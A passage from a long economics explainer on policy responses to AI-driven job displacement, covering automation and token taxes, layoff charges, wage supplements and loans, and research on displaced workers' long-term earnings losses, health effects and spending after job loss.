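He compares these thresholds with outside estimates of how much AI raises productivity. One, based on the working hours that people say AI saves them, is a gain of 1.4%. Two scenarios based on OECD work give gains of about 4% and 9%. Against the 7.2% threshold, the highest estimate favours the fast transition and the others favour the slow one. AI progress since those estimates could well push the gain higher, which would strengthen the case for the fast transition. But more capable AI might also automate more work. If it took over 45% of work instead of 35%, the threshold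 would rise to 9.9%.

The calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Giving more weight to households that have run out of cash would raise the threshold and so favour slower adoption. But productivity figures leave out some of what people gain from AI. For example, a patient who gets an AI-designed drug five years late may lose far more than the drug's price.

Governments could also slow automation without a new tax by cutting existing tax breaks for it. American tax law favours automation over labour in some respects, and Beraja and Zorzi read their results as a reason to reduce such subsidies temporarily. South Korea cut its tax credit for investment in automation, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that this may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

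### Deciding what to tax

Nevada taxes transport companies that use driverless vehicles, and the Swiss canton of Geneva has considered a tax on automated checkouts. These machines are easy to count, but it is harder to measure how much work a language model automates, because an insurer might use the same subscription to replace one employee and help another work faster.

Token taxes avoid the question by charging for all AI use. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours them, argues that they are the only robot taxes that are both based on use and auditable, and that they pose little risk to innovation. But AI companies decide what counts as a token. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that the price of a token has reportedly fallen by a factor of about 200 a year, so a fixed charge per token would soon be either too small to matter or ruinously high. Taxing a percentage of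 revenue, as one version of the tax in the AI Tax and Work Protection Act does, avoids that problem.

The tax rates in that bill would barely slow automation. If the AI that replaces Joe costs $300 a week, a 3% tax adds $9, compared with the $315 needed under the layoff trap model. A tax large enough to stop the employer from replacing Joe would more than double the price of AI, including for a doctor who uses it to write up notes.

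Raising the price of AI could even raise unemployment. In Fofanah's simulation, AI increases unemployment by 4.1 percentage points when it costs 70% of the human wage, but by 7.5 points when it costs 90%. Cheap AI lets firms expand, and some of the new positions go to people. But the simulation doesn't include cases where AI costs more than a person, so it can't show what a heavy tax would do.

Governments could instead charge firms for every layoff, whatever the cause, so that nobody would have to define automation. Beraja and Zorzi suggest a narrower version, with compulsory severance pay or higher payroll taxes for firms that automate and lay people off. The taxes that fund American unemployment insurance already charge firms for layoffs, though too weakly to matter much. Severance pay also gets cash to people like Joe on the day they need it.

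However, firms that expect to pay a charge for layoffs hire more cautiously. The charge also doesn't apply to jobs that firms never create. In Fofanah's model, when dismissals are too expensive to be worthwhile, people still lose about 40% as many jobs to AI as before, because AI fills openings that would have gone to them. A new company run by AI agents, like the ones Imas and colleagues imagine, would avoid the charge because it would have nobody to lay off, while its competitors would have to pay it when they closed.

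*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) gives a different reason for taxing AI, finding that a tax becomes worthwhile once office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. This signal to start the tax would be easier to observe than the amount of automation inside firms, but by then many office workers might already have lost pay.

### Production and AI models abroad

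If only one country slows automation, it may lose the work anyway. An American insurer that has to pay a high tax on AI can send its claims to a contractor in a country without the tax. Its American claims workers would still lose their jobs, and the United States would collect less revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede this point and suggest either international coordination or a border charge, like those some governments apply to imports made with high carbon emissions.

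The AI itself can also come from abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* discusses technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's argument that a domestic AI tax would make untaxed foreign models more attractive and require intrusive surveillance to enforce. Taxing payments to foreign AI companies as the money leaves the country would partly address these problems, because large firms already keep records of their purchases. It would do little about models that anyone can download and run, paying only for electricity and hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that, without international cooperation, multinational technology companies would avoid such taxes through tax havens and internal transfers.

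The risk of jobs moving abroad varies by industry. Hospitals and restaurants have to stay near their customers, but the clerical work most exposed to AI is among the easiest to relocate.

### Helping workers directly

If displaced workers' main problem is that they can't borrow, giving or lending them money is the most direct solution. Beraja and Zorzi agree that a government able to remove the borrowing constraint entirely would have no efficiency reason to slow automation. They study a tax on automation because they doubt any government could remove the constraint entirely.

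Wage supplements that help displaced workers as much as the tax does would be hard to fund. The average worker in an automated occupation would need an estimated $19,116 in present value. For the 1980 workforce, the total would be $1.1 trillion, and the government would still be about $923 billion short after taxing other workers. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022.

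The total is so large because the supplements go to more than half the workforce. Paying the same amount per person to only the 6.1 million Americans with high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt would cost about $117 billion. A wage supplement also just transfers money, whereas slowing automation reduces total output. Direct help therefore looks better when displacement is limited to a few occupations. A tax on automation looks better when displacement is so widespread that nobody can tell who needs help, because the government can tax investment without knowing which workers that investment displaces.

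Loans would cost the government less than supplements. In the earlier calculation, lending the household $12,000 removed about 70% of the harm from being unable to smooth its spending. If a public lender could do that reliably, much of the efficiency argument for slowing automation would disappear. But some borrowers would never earn enough to repay, and loans would not shorten the queue for retraining.

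More retraining capacity would shorten the slowdown. In an earlier version of his paper, from February 2026, Levy Yeyati argues that governments should invest in retraining and then let adoption speed up. In the November version, the productivity gain needed to justify the fast transition falls from 7.2% to 3.4% when capacity doubles. Adding instructors and training places takes years, so this works only if governments start well before the layoffs.

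## How much displaced workers lose, and for how long

More training places would shorten the wait for a new job, but that job may still pay less than the old one. Savings and benefits can help more if pay recovers within a year or two than if it stays low. Economists have followed American workers for up to 20 years after a layoff and found that, on average, they have lasting losses in pay.

### Comparing leavers with stayers

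Subtracting new pay from old pay tends to understate the loss. Pay often starts to fall before the layoff, for instance when a struggling firm cuts overtime, and it would probably have grown if the firm had stayed healthy. Researchers therefore look for firms that have shed a large part of their workforce, where most leavers had little choice. They compare the leavers' earnings with those of workers who kept their jobs:

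loss in year t = (Sₜ − S₀) − (Dₜ − D₀)

D is the average earnings of displaced workers, S is the average earnings of those who stayed in their jobs, and 0 marks a period before the trouble began.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, applied this method to Pennsylvania's earnings records. They studied people who had worked for one firm for at least six years and left between 1980 and 1986, after it had shrunk by at least 30% from its 1970s peak. These are the average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, of those who left at the end of 1981:

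| | 1974–79 | 1981 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in late 1981 | $21,868 | $20,258 | $19,759 |
| Kept their jobs | $24,672 | $25,200 | $27,767 |
| Gap | $2,804 | $4,942 | $8,008 |

The gap in annual pay between the two groups grew by about $5,200, which is a better estimate of what the layoff cost than the $499 drop in the leavers' own annual pay from 1981 to 1986.

Across all the years studied, displaced workers lost about 40% of their earlier pay in the first year and 25% in the fifth, with little sign of further recovery. If the loss lasted until retirement, the total would be worth about $80,000 at the time. Even if time out of work caused all of the loss in the first year and a half, it would account for at most a quarter of that total.

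### Who the comparison leaves out

Workers with that much seniority made up only about 18% of displaced Americans in the early 1980s. Later studies usually require three years in the old job, which still excludes most displaced workers. Of the 7.4 million Americans displaced in 2023–25, 4.1 million had held their jobs for less than three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). Many studies also leave out firms with fewer than 50 employees, because a small firm can lose 30% of its staff when a few people quit.

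*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) reports that people with less than three years in the job also lose earnings, though less than those with long service. Surveys that include small firms give similar results to official records. Many layoffs, perhaps most, do little financial harm. This research deliberately examines a kind that often does cause harm, so its averages don't represent everyone who loses a job.

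About a quarter of the long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left their firms never earned a wage in the state again, because they had moved away, become self-employed or stopped working. Jacobson and colleagues left them out of their estimates. Counting them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points.

Comparing displaced workers with people who keep the same job for years can instead overstate the loss, because some displaced workers would have quit or been dismissed even without a mass layoff. Davis and von Wachter report that including people who leave for these reasons in the comparison group reduces the estimated loss by about a quarter, although they think the true loss is closer to the higher figure. Firms may also lay off their least productive workers first, which would inflate the estimate too. But when researchers avoided this problem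 by comparing everyone at shrinking firms with everyone at stable ones, they found very similar losses.

### Good years and bad years

Davis and von Wachter used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure how losses vary with the state of the economy. Their main results are for men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. They added up the losses over 20 years, discounting later ones by 5% a year. The last column below applies their results to Ruth and Joe's old pay of $52,000 a year.

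| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss, in years of old pay | Loss on $52,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $55,000 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | $81,000 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | $82,000 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | $108,000 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $147,000 |

Even in the best years, the average loss would be slightly more than Ruth's savings. In the worst years, it would be nearly three times as much.

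Men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25% less in the first year than they otherwise would have, and those who lost them in a recession earned 39% less. Ten to 20 years later, the losses were still about 10% and 15% to 20%, respectively. The first year accounted for only about a sixth of the total loss in both cases, so displaced workers lose most of the money after they have gone back to work.

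The 15% pay cut in the earlier calculation is therefore a reasonable middle value. For the long spell at a γ of 2, being unable to smooth spending would account for 42% of the harm with a 10% cut, 33% with the original 15% cut, and 26% with a 20% cut.

Unemployment was 4.3% in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which would put new layoffs in the mildest row of the table. But in the bureau's survey of displaced workers that month, 49% of re-employed full-time workers earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. Just over a quarter of those who reported both their old and new pay had taken a cut of 20% or more, according to the bureau's *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* (2026).

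One possible reason is that employers are laying off few workers but also hiring few, so the low unemployment rate may make finding work look easier than it is. If AI displaced many people at once, their outcomes would probably be closer to those in the bottom row.

### Why pay stays low

Unlike most states, Washington records workers' hours as well as their earnings, so its data can be used to separate the effect of lower hourly pay from that of shorter hours. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, used these records to follow people who lost their jobs in 2008–10 after at least six years with one employer. Almost all of their earnings loss in the first year came from working fewer hours. Five years after the layoff, they earned 16% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs, and about 70% of that loss came from lower hourly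 pay.

More than half of the fall in displaced workers' hourly pay in Washington came from losing a good match between a particular worker and a particular employer. A claims handler might know her old insurer's software, its odd policies and which brokers to ring, and another insurer that pays just as well has no use for much of that knowledge. Economists often suppose that displaced workers move from firms that pay everyone well to firms that pay everyone badly, but such moves explained only 17% of the fall, and 70% of the workers went to employers that generally paid as well as the old one or better. Lachowska and colleagues attribute the remaining 26% to the job loss itself, including lost seniority and employers' suspicion of people who have been laid off.

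Factory workers in Pennsylvania had similar losses. Five years after losing their jobs, those who found work in the same industry were still losing 17% of their old pay, and those who left manufacturing were losing 38%.

The Austrians who received severance pay searched for longer but did not find noticeably better-paid work, although a longer search ought to help if the main problem is losing a job that suited them. A few extra weeks of searching may not be enough, because people often find a job that suits them only after trying several.

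*Job Displacement and Job Mobility*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that people who change jobs with little time out of work move to better-paid jobs, while those who spend a long time out of work move to worse ones and suffer lasting losses. Time out of work explains these differences much better than the condition of the old firm. This is consistent with wage insurance's emphasis on returning to work quickly, but it doesn't prove that delay causes the loss, because someone whose skills have lost their value would search longer and earn less anyway.

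### Other countries, and who loses most

In 2023, Antoine Bertheau and colleagues used the same method to compare displaced workers' losses in seven European countries. Workers in Denmark and Sweden lost the least, and those in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, mainly because fewer of them found another job. Losses tended to be smaller in countries that used more training and job-search help. Moving to lower-paying employers explained 40% to 95% of the fall in wages, far more than in Washington, so the cause of the pay cut may depend on the country.

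The most detailed evidence on who loses most also comes from Sweden. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) covers about 180,000 people who lost their jobs when 21,000 workplaces closed between 1997 and 2014. Unlike most American studies, it could include workplaces with as few as five employees. On average, earnings fell by 24% in the first year and were still 8% lower in the tenth. These losses are close to the American results for good economic years.

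Losses vary very widely around the average. Athey and colleagues repeatedly split workers by characteristics such as age, industry and region to separate large losses from small ones, then tested the resulting predictions on workers they had left out. The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses lost almost half of their earnings in the first year, about eight times as much as the tenth with the smallest. Even among workers from the same closed workplace, the most vulnerable tenth lost 40% and the least vulnerable tenth lost 12%.

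Workers in the middle of the range lost money partly because their new jobs paid less, while the worst-hit workers lost it mainly because they were out of work, many of them for years. Swedish taxes and benefits cushion the worst-hit workers more than other displaced workers, but less than they used to.

### Age, education and place

**Age.** Whether young or old workers lose more depends on the measure. Davis and von Wachter found that men in their twenties lost the equivalent of 2.1 years of their previous pay, compared with 1.8 years for men in their forties. But the younger men had been earning less and had decades of raises ahead, so they lost a smaller share of what they would have earned. That share was about 10% for men in their twenties, 16% for men in their forties and 24% for men in their fifties, although the figures for the two older groups cover fewer years.

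Older workers also find it harder to get another job. In January 2026, 73% of displaced Americans aged 25 to 54 were working again, but only 57% of those aged 55 to 64. In Sweden, older workers lost more at every level of education.

**Education.** Athey and colleagues found that less educated workers lost more at every age, whereas Braga's American study found much larger pay cuts for graduates than for high school dropouts. The results may differ partly because Braga measured wages, which only people with jobs have, while Athey and colleagues measured earnings and included people who earned nothing.

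Both results could hold in the same country. Braga reports pay cuts of 20% for graduates and 3% for dropouts. If all displaced graduates found work but only three-quarters of displaced dropouts did, total earnings would fall by 20% for graduates and 27% for dropouts. Dropouts would then lose a larger share of their earnings, even though graduates took the larger pay cut. Differences between the two countries may also matter.

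The occupation displaced workers move into also affects how well they recover. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which workers who moved into more skilled occupations caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved into less skilled ones never did.

Displaced workers lose more where the local economy is weak. A Pennsylvanian who lost a job in Philadelphia in 1985, when the local economy was strong, could expect to earn 19% less five years later. For one who lost a job in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the steel slump was at its worst, the loss was 34%. Swedish workers lost more in thinly populated areas with high unemployment and few industries, and hardly any of them moved away to find work. The office jobs most exposed to AI are often in cities, which should limit the losses, though less so if every insurer in a city cut its claims department in the same year.

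### When technology changes the old occupation

These averages cover every kind of mass layoff, from steel mill closures to bank mergers. Workers whose jobs changed while they held them might lose more, because fewer employers want their skills.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. They used online job advertisements to measure how much employers' demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They then compared that growth with the change in displaced workers' pay after the layoff.

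Workers from the occupations that had changed fastest lost the most. The Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, a summary of the research, attributes this result to people who left those occupations. A bookkeeper who has used the same program for 15 years may find that every vacancy requires a newer one, and so take a lower-paid job that needs only the skills she has. If she could learn the new program in a few months, training would protect her pay better than any cash benefit.

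AI might not follow this pattern. Most software of that period added to what an office worker had to know, but AI can also reduce it. If a claims handler no longer needs to memorise the policy rules, more people can do the job and it may pay less. She would still know how to do her old work, so training her for it wouldn't restore her wage.

Age may also matter. Manning and Aguirre cite evidence that technologies which make workers more productive reduced older workers' earnings but had essentially no effect on younger workers' earnings.

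### How short the record on AI is

Nobody can yet know how much a worker displaced by AI will lose over ten years. Challenger has tracked AI as a reason for job cuts only since 2023, according to WorldatWork. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* describes AI's effect on the labour market before then as slight or nonexistent. The longest possible record therefore covers less than four years. Jacobson and colleagues needed five years of data after the layoff to show that losses in Pennsylvania had stopped shrinking.

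Most existing research compares occupations and doesn't follow people who have lost their jobs. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites American payroll data showing that entry-level employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish records showing that AI chatbots had minimal effects on earnings and hours.

Such averages can hide large individual losses. If 1% of workers in an occupation lose their jobs and then earn 25% less, the occupation's average pay falls by only 0.25%, which ordinary raises would conceal.

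*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports that most studies have found no clear decline in employment in occupations exposed to AI compared with others, but that the data are too imprecise to exclude a substantial one. If the hours of work that AI does rise in proportion to exposure, neither of the paper's two main comparisons can rule out that firms cut employment by the full amount of those hours.

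Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that the government and researchers lack detailed, timely and impartial data on how AI affects workers. Earnings records that also gave each worker's occupation would let researchers apply the Pennsylvania method to exposed jobs. For now, older layoffs are the best guide to what displaced workers will lose. Actual losses could be larger if AI destroys the value of a skill everywhere at once, or smaller if it creates well-paid work for the people it displaces.

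### Health and early death

The harm from losing a job goes beyond pay. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the work histories of Pennsylvanian men with national death records up to 2006. According to Davis and von Wachter's summary, the men's death rate soon after losing a stable job was up to twice that of comparable workers, and it was still noticeably higher 20 years later. If the difference lasted until they died, it would shorten their lives by 1 to 1.5 years.

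That is close to a worst case, because Pennsylvania's recession and the men's earnings losses were both unusually severe. But studies from Sweden and Norway also found higher death rates in the years after displacement, so public health care and generous benefits don't remove the danger. Surveys also link layoffs to strokes and heart attacks.

Job loss also harms workers' families in ways that displaced workers' wage records don't show. Children do worse at school after a parent loses a job, and a lasting fall in a father's earnings appears to reduce what his sons go on to earn.

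### Clerical workers and well-paid professionals

Many clerical workers do routine tasks, and some of the clerical occupations most exposed to AI have an older workforce. In Sweden, the best simple rule for predicting large losses was to look for older workers in routine occupations. If that holds for AI, the main danger for a 58-year-old office clerk is that she won't work again for years, if at all. Neither wage insurance nor 26 weeks of benefits would replace much of her lost income.

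The American figures don't yet show clerical workers doing worse than other workers. In January 2026, 69% of displaced sales and office workers had found new jobs, compared with 65% of managers and professionals, a difference too small to mean much. Two years earlier, 68% of displaced office and administrative staff were working again, compared with 56% of those from management, business and finance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job* (2024). In August 2025, unemployed office staff and managers had both been looking for work for a median of 12.2 weeks, according to the Bureau's *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*. However, these office workers could still move to other office jobs.

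People who lost jobs in Ruth and Joe's industry have lost relatively little income in the past. Pennsylvanians who lost jobs in finance, insurance and real estate were earning only 3.5% less than expected five years later, by far the smallest loss of any industry. But the sample included just 183 of them, and the industry was growing quickly at the time. Finance workers displaced in 2023–25 had more varied results. Among those who had found full-time work and reported their pay, 29% earned at least a fifth less than before, and 31% earned at least a fifth more.

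If the Swedish and American findings on graduates are both right, a displaced professional is more likely to face a large pay cut than years without work. A programmer earning $150,000 who took a 20% cut would lose $30,000 a year, and the trade programme's salary limit would have excluded her from wage insurance.

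## How far spending falls after job loss, and what savings prevent

Ruth and Joe each lost $20,000 in wages, but only Joe fell behind on the rent. Pay records don't show this difference, so economists look at what households spend to find out how much their savings protect them.

Spending is a better guide to well-being than income, because a household can use savings, loans or a partner's wage to keep buying what it needs after a job loss. Around the time of the 2008 recession, American households' income fell by about half after a job loss, and unemployment benefits replaced about half of the loss, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The importance of unemployment benefits for protecting against income drops*. Spending usually falls by much less than income.

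Spending is an imperfect measure because a family that puts off buying a car can keep driving the old one. Researchers therefore focus on food, fuel and other things people use up quickly.

### From yearly surveys to monthly bank records

Gruber (1997), in *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance*, used a long-running American survey that asked families each year what they spent on food. He compared people who became unemployed between 1968 and 1987 in states and years with different benefit levels. On average, their food spending fell by 7%. Where benefits replaced ten percentage points more of a worker's previous wages, the fall was 2.7 points smaller. Gruber concluded that without unemployment insurance, spending would have fallen more than three times as far. That figure is an extrapolation, because every state paid some benefits.

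His sample had only about 1,600 households, and such surveys usually record a family's spending just once while someone is out of work. Tax records cover far more people. In countries where they also record wealth, such as Sweden, researchers can estimate a household's spending for the year by subtracting its saving from its income. But a yearly total can't show how spending changes in the month when benefits stop.

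In *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, Ganong and Noel (2019) used bank records to follow 182,000 households that received unemployment benefits in their JPMorgan Chase accounts between 2014 and mid-2016. Their main results come from 17 states where benefits lasted six months. Spending on nondurables, such as food, fuel and clothes, fell by 6% when the worker lost the job and then by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted. When benefits ran out, it fell by another 12%, more than all the earlier falls combined, to roughly a fifth below its level before the job loss.

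The households in the bank records had 83% of their normal income on average while receiving benefits and 54% afterwards, mostly because someone else was earning too. The household in the earlier calculation had 40% and then 25%. If spending fell by 8% for six months and by 20% for the next twelve, the harm at a γ of 2 would be 3.5 months of normal consumption before counting any pay cut, compared with 45 months for the household in the long spell.

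So that household is an extreme but possible case. An average also understates the harm, because a 40% cut in one family's spending does more harm than 20% cuts in two families' spending. A year after benefits end, some families will have used up savings they still had in the first few months.

Differences between state rules show that unemployment benefits affect spending. Florida's benefits lasted four months at the time, and spending there dropped after four months instead of six. Ganong and Noel compared 20 states and estimate that each extra dollar of benefits raised nondurable spending by 27 cents in the first month. On that basis, the temporary shortage of money explains $127 of the $158 drop in monthly spending at the start of unemployment.

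This supports the view that the unemployed mainly lack cash, at least in the early months. If fear of lower pay in the next job had caused most of the fall in spending, benefits would have made less difference. But some households may not have adjusted yet to a pay cut that will last for years.

### What households give up

Most American households seem to keep up their payments and cut back on food and medical care, unlike Joe in the opening example, who missed the car payment before he gave up the dentist. When benefits ended, spending on groceries fell by 16%, at drugstores by 15% and on patients' own share of medical bills by 14%. Payments for utilities, insurance, instalment loans and credit cards fell only slightly.

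Spending stayed low for at least five months, too long for people to have just been using up food they already had. Ganong and Noel cite diet research in which a similar gap in grocery spending accompanied a nine-percentage-point fall in the share of households eating any fresh fruit. But bank records don't include free meals or groceries from relatives, so some families ate better than you would guess from their spending.

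A minority of people who lose their jobs miss debt payments. *Can the Unemployed Borrow?* (Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips, 2018) linked credit reports to earnings records in 11 states to study people who had been in their job for at least three years and lost it in a mass layoff between 2003 and 2007. A year after the layoff, the share who had been at least 30 days late on a debt was about 3 percentage points higher than among similar workers who kept their jobs. The share at least 60 days late on a mortgage was nearly 1 point higher. After four years, displaced workers were still almost 2 points more likely to have a debt with a collection agency.

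After a job loss, a typical household's bill payments hardly change, but a few households suffer damage that lasts for years. Even in Denmark, where unemployment benefits can last two years, job loss raised the share of people in arrears by half a percentage point, from about 5%.

### How Danish households covered the loss

*How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* (Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) combined accounts at Denmark's largest bank with government records of wages, benefits, mortgages and family ties. The study followed about 10,000 people who lost a job between 2010 and 2015, including those who soon found another. Over two years, the lost wages came to nearly seven months of the household's normal income. Government payments replaced about two-thirds of that, leaving a loss of 2.4 months' income.

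The table shows how households covered that remaining loss and divides the households by whether, about two years earlier, they had liquid wealth worth at least two months' income. The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because Andersen and colleagues estimated each row separately.

| Share of the income loss covered by | All households | Under two months' income in liquid wealth | Two months or more |
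|---|---|---|---|
| Spending less | 30% | 41% | 11% |
| Drawing on liquid wealth or adding less to it | 49% | 31% | 65% |
| Money from family, friends and other sources | 10% | 22% | −2% |
| A partner's higher pay | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Borrowing more or repaying less | 5% | 5% | 7% |

A household with a normal income of $4,000 a month would lose about $9,400. It would cover $4,600 of that from liquid wealth and $2,900 by spending less. Liquid wealth covered about half of the income loss, or 70% of the loss that remained after spending cuts. Many households had been saving each month, so some of this money came from stopping those contributions rather than from withdrawing savings.

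Partners earned only a little more after the job loss, and partners without a job were no more likely to find one. The wages partners already earned helped more. Job loss cost single people 3.6 months of household income, but couples only 1.5 months. Single people covered 36% of their loss by spending less, compared with 22% for couples.

Workers under 47 had less in the bank than older workers. They lost less income, because they earned more in new jobs, but they covered 46% of the loss by cutting their spending, compared with 21% for the older group. If AI displaces junior staff first, households will therefore cover a larger share of the loss by cutting their spending.

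### Whether the savings or the savers make the difference

Relative to the size of their loss, Danish households with a small buffer cut their spending about four times as much as those with a large one. These estimates are imprecise, and chance alone would be likely to produce a difference of up to about 30 percentage points. But Ganong and Noel found the same pattern in the United States. The third of households with the least liquid wealth relative to their spending cut back more than the others, both when the job ended and when benefits ran out.

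A hand-to-mouth household given two months' income might not behave like a household that had saved the money. People who build up savings may be more patient, and so would ration whatever they had. They may also earn more, expect to find work sooner or have parents who could help.

Family help can also hide part of the difference that savings make to spending. Danish households with little liquid wealth covered 22% of their loss with money from family, friends and other sources, while those with more liquid wealth got nothing extra this way. Without that help, the households with little liquid wealth would probably have cut their spending further.

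Comparing similar people who happened to receive different amounts of cash is more informative. Differences in benefits between American states come close to allowing this comparison, and the extra cash clearly raised spending. Danes who received a large severance payment also kept their spending closer to normal over the next two years than those who didn't, even though the two groups' other income fell by a similar amount. The Danish comparison is weaker because employers don't hand out severance at random.

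Cash does protect spending, then, but how long the protection lasts depends on how quickly people use the money.

### An end date that people could foresee

A household that knows its benefits will stop after six months can prepare without a loan by setting aside part of each payment. Its spending would then decline gradually and barely change in the month benefits stopped. The sudden 12% drop in spending shows that many households hadn't prepared.

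New Jersey provides more evidence of this. Unemployment benefits there start so quickly that many people receive their first payment around the time of their last wage. Their average income rises by 10% that month, and their spending rises too, even though they know the extra money won't come again.

Ganong and Noel considered other explanations for the drop in spending. People who reach the last month of benefits without a job might cut back because they have learned that their search is going badly. About 26% of people found work in the last month of benefits, compared with 19% the month before. That increase would have to be more than twice as large to explain the drop. Having more time to cook doesn't explain it either, since people were already at home.

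A model fits the records much better if it assumes that about a quarter of people are present-biased, meaning they care much more about today than about any later date. Ganong and Noel estimate that these people count anything in the future at about half its value. They intend to start saving next month, then put it off again when the month comes. They also put off looking for work, so they make up a third of the people still unemployed when benefits end.

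The same model, which Ganong and Noel built without data from Florida, predicted spending there better than a model of patient households did. But incomes and spending vary too much from month to month to confirm that people divide into savers and spenders.

Some people prepare for a job loss they know is coming. Danish white-collar workers, who get at least three months' notice of a layoff, started cutting their spending up to five months before their pay stopped. Blue-collar workers, who often get much shorter notice, spent as usual until the month they lost their jobs.

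Planning ahead would help the household in the long spell only a little. Suppose it knew on the first day that it would have $1,600 a month for six months and $1,000 a month for the next twelve. It could save $400 of its benefit in each of the first six months and spend $1,200 a month throughout. Before counting the pay cut, this would reduce the harm at a γ of 2 from 45 months of normal consumption to 42, because the benefit is too small for the household to save much of it. Planning matters far more to someone who receives a large sum at once.

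### Severance pay in São Paulo

In Brazil, a laid-off worker receives severance pay and can withdraw the balance of a compulsory savings account. Together these averaged 4.7 months' wages in Gerard and Naritomi's *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*. The worker can also claim up to five monthly unemployment payments, each worth about 75% of the old wage.

The state of São Paulo rewards shoppers who give their identity number at the till, because it wants shops to report their sales for tax. Gerard and Naritomi matched the resulting receipts to job records to see what workers bought before and after a layoff.

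Workers bought 31% more in the month of the layoff than before it, and 38% more in the month after. Even purchases of food, fuel and similar goods rose by 17%, so workers weren't only replacing durable goods such as fridges. By the fourth month they were buying 4% less than before the layoff, and after a year 14% less. Workers fired for misconduct, who therefore received no payments, cut their purchases by as much as 26%.

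Gerard and Naritomi calculate that the layoff reduced purchases by an average of 9% over five years. Workers could therefore have avoided most of the later hardship by saving more of the lump sum. They had good reason to save, because most of those who went back to work took a pay cut. Purchases also fell by 8% to 13% when the unemployment payments ended, although workers could have kept part of the lump sum for the months that followed.

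The receipts leave out rent and services and capture only about a sixth of household spending, so total spending may have followed a different path. Some of the buying may also have been sensible. The compulsory account barely kept up with inflation, and workers couldn't normally withdraw from it, so a layoff may have been their first chance to buy something they had needed for years. People who immediately found a new job bought just as much extra as the rest, with no lasting fall in purchases afterwards.

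Even so, most of the Brazilian applicants for unemployment benefits whom Gerard and Naritomi interviewed said they wouldn't want to receive all the money at once, although a lump sum would have left them better off financially. Many explained that they needed to control their spending.

The Danes with severance pay also spent more just before their jobs ended, but they kept enough to limit the fall in their spending over the next two years. Lump sums can therefore lead to overspending, but they don't always. The Danish group may have been better paid or more used to saving, so it is hard to say which country is the better guide to how American workers would behave.

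### Borrowing after a layoff

A bank is unlikely to give Joe a new loan while he has no wage, but he may be able to use credit he already has. The displaced workers whom Braxton and colleagues studied had unused credit on cards and other credit lines averaging 43% of a year's pay before the layoff. Their credit limits averaged about $27,000, and a year after the layoff they had fallen by only about $1,700 relative to those of workers who kept their jobs. Lenders set these limits in advance, and the limits don't depend on the customer's later income.

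On average, displaced workers borrowed no more than others did, but their reactions varied. About a third borrowed more, another third defaulted or paid down debt, and the rest did neither. Ganong and Noel also found little added borrowing overall, with card balances rising by only about $20 a month during unemployment.

Whether workers borrowed depended largely on their credit scores. The fifth of workers with the best scores had unused credit worth more than two years' pay, and they replaced over 20% of their lost earnings by borrowing. The two-fifths with the worst scores reduced their debts, partly by defaulting. Credit therefore gives the least help to the people most likely to be short of cash. It was also probably easier to get in 2003–07 than it would be if AI were displacing many people at once.

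In the 2018 draft, Braxton and colleagues estimated that the best replacement rate for benefits across the population as a whole was 54%, well above the 42% they took as current policy. In a 2020 version, they put the best rate at 38.3%, slightly below a current 41.2%. Both times, they found that easier credit reduces the need for benefits, but the change in their estimate makes the study a poor basis for choosing a particular rate.

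### Monthly payments or a lump sum

Suppose the household in the long spell gets $12,000 in severance. If it spends the money during the six months when it receives benefits, the harm at a γ of 2 falls by 8 months of normal consumption. If it saves the money for the twelve months after benefits end, the harm falls by 24 months, three times as much.

Nobody knows on the day of a layoff how long the job search will last, so an employer or a government couldn't time the payments perfectly. But twelve monthly payments of $1,000, starting immediately, would still reduce the harm by 18 months, more than twice what the household gains by spending the money in the first six months.

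Ganong and Noel reach a similar conclusion about unemployment insurance. They estimate that paying benefits for longer smooths spending four times as effectively as raising the weekly amount. They also find that longer benefits are better at equal cost after accounting for the effect on job search.

Lump sums can also pay for a course, a move or a deposit on a cheaper flat, and they don't cause moral hazard. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Figueiredo and colleagues finding that displaced workers who received a lump sum were much less likely than others to drop out of permanent employment. The effect was twice as large among those short of cash.

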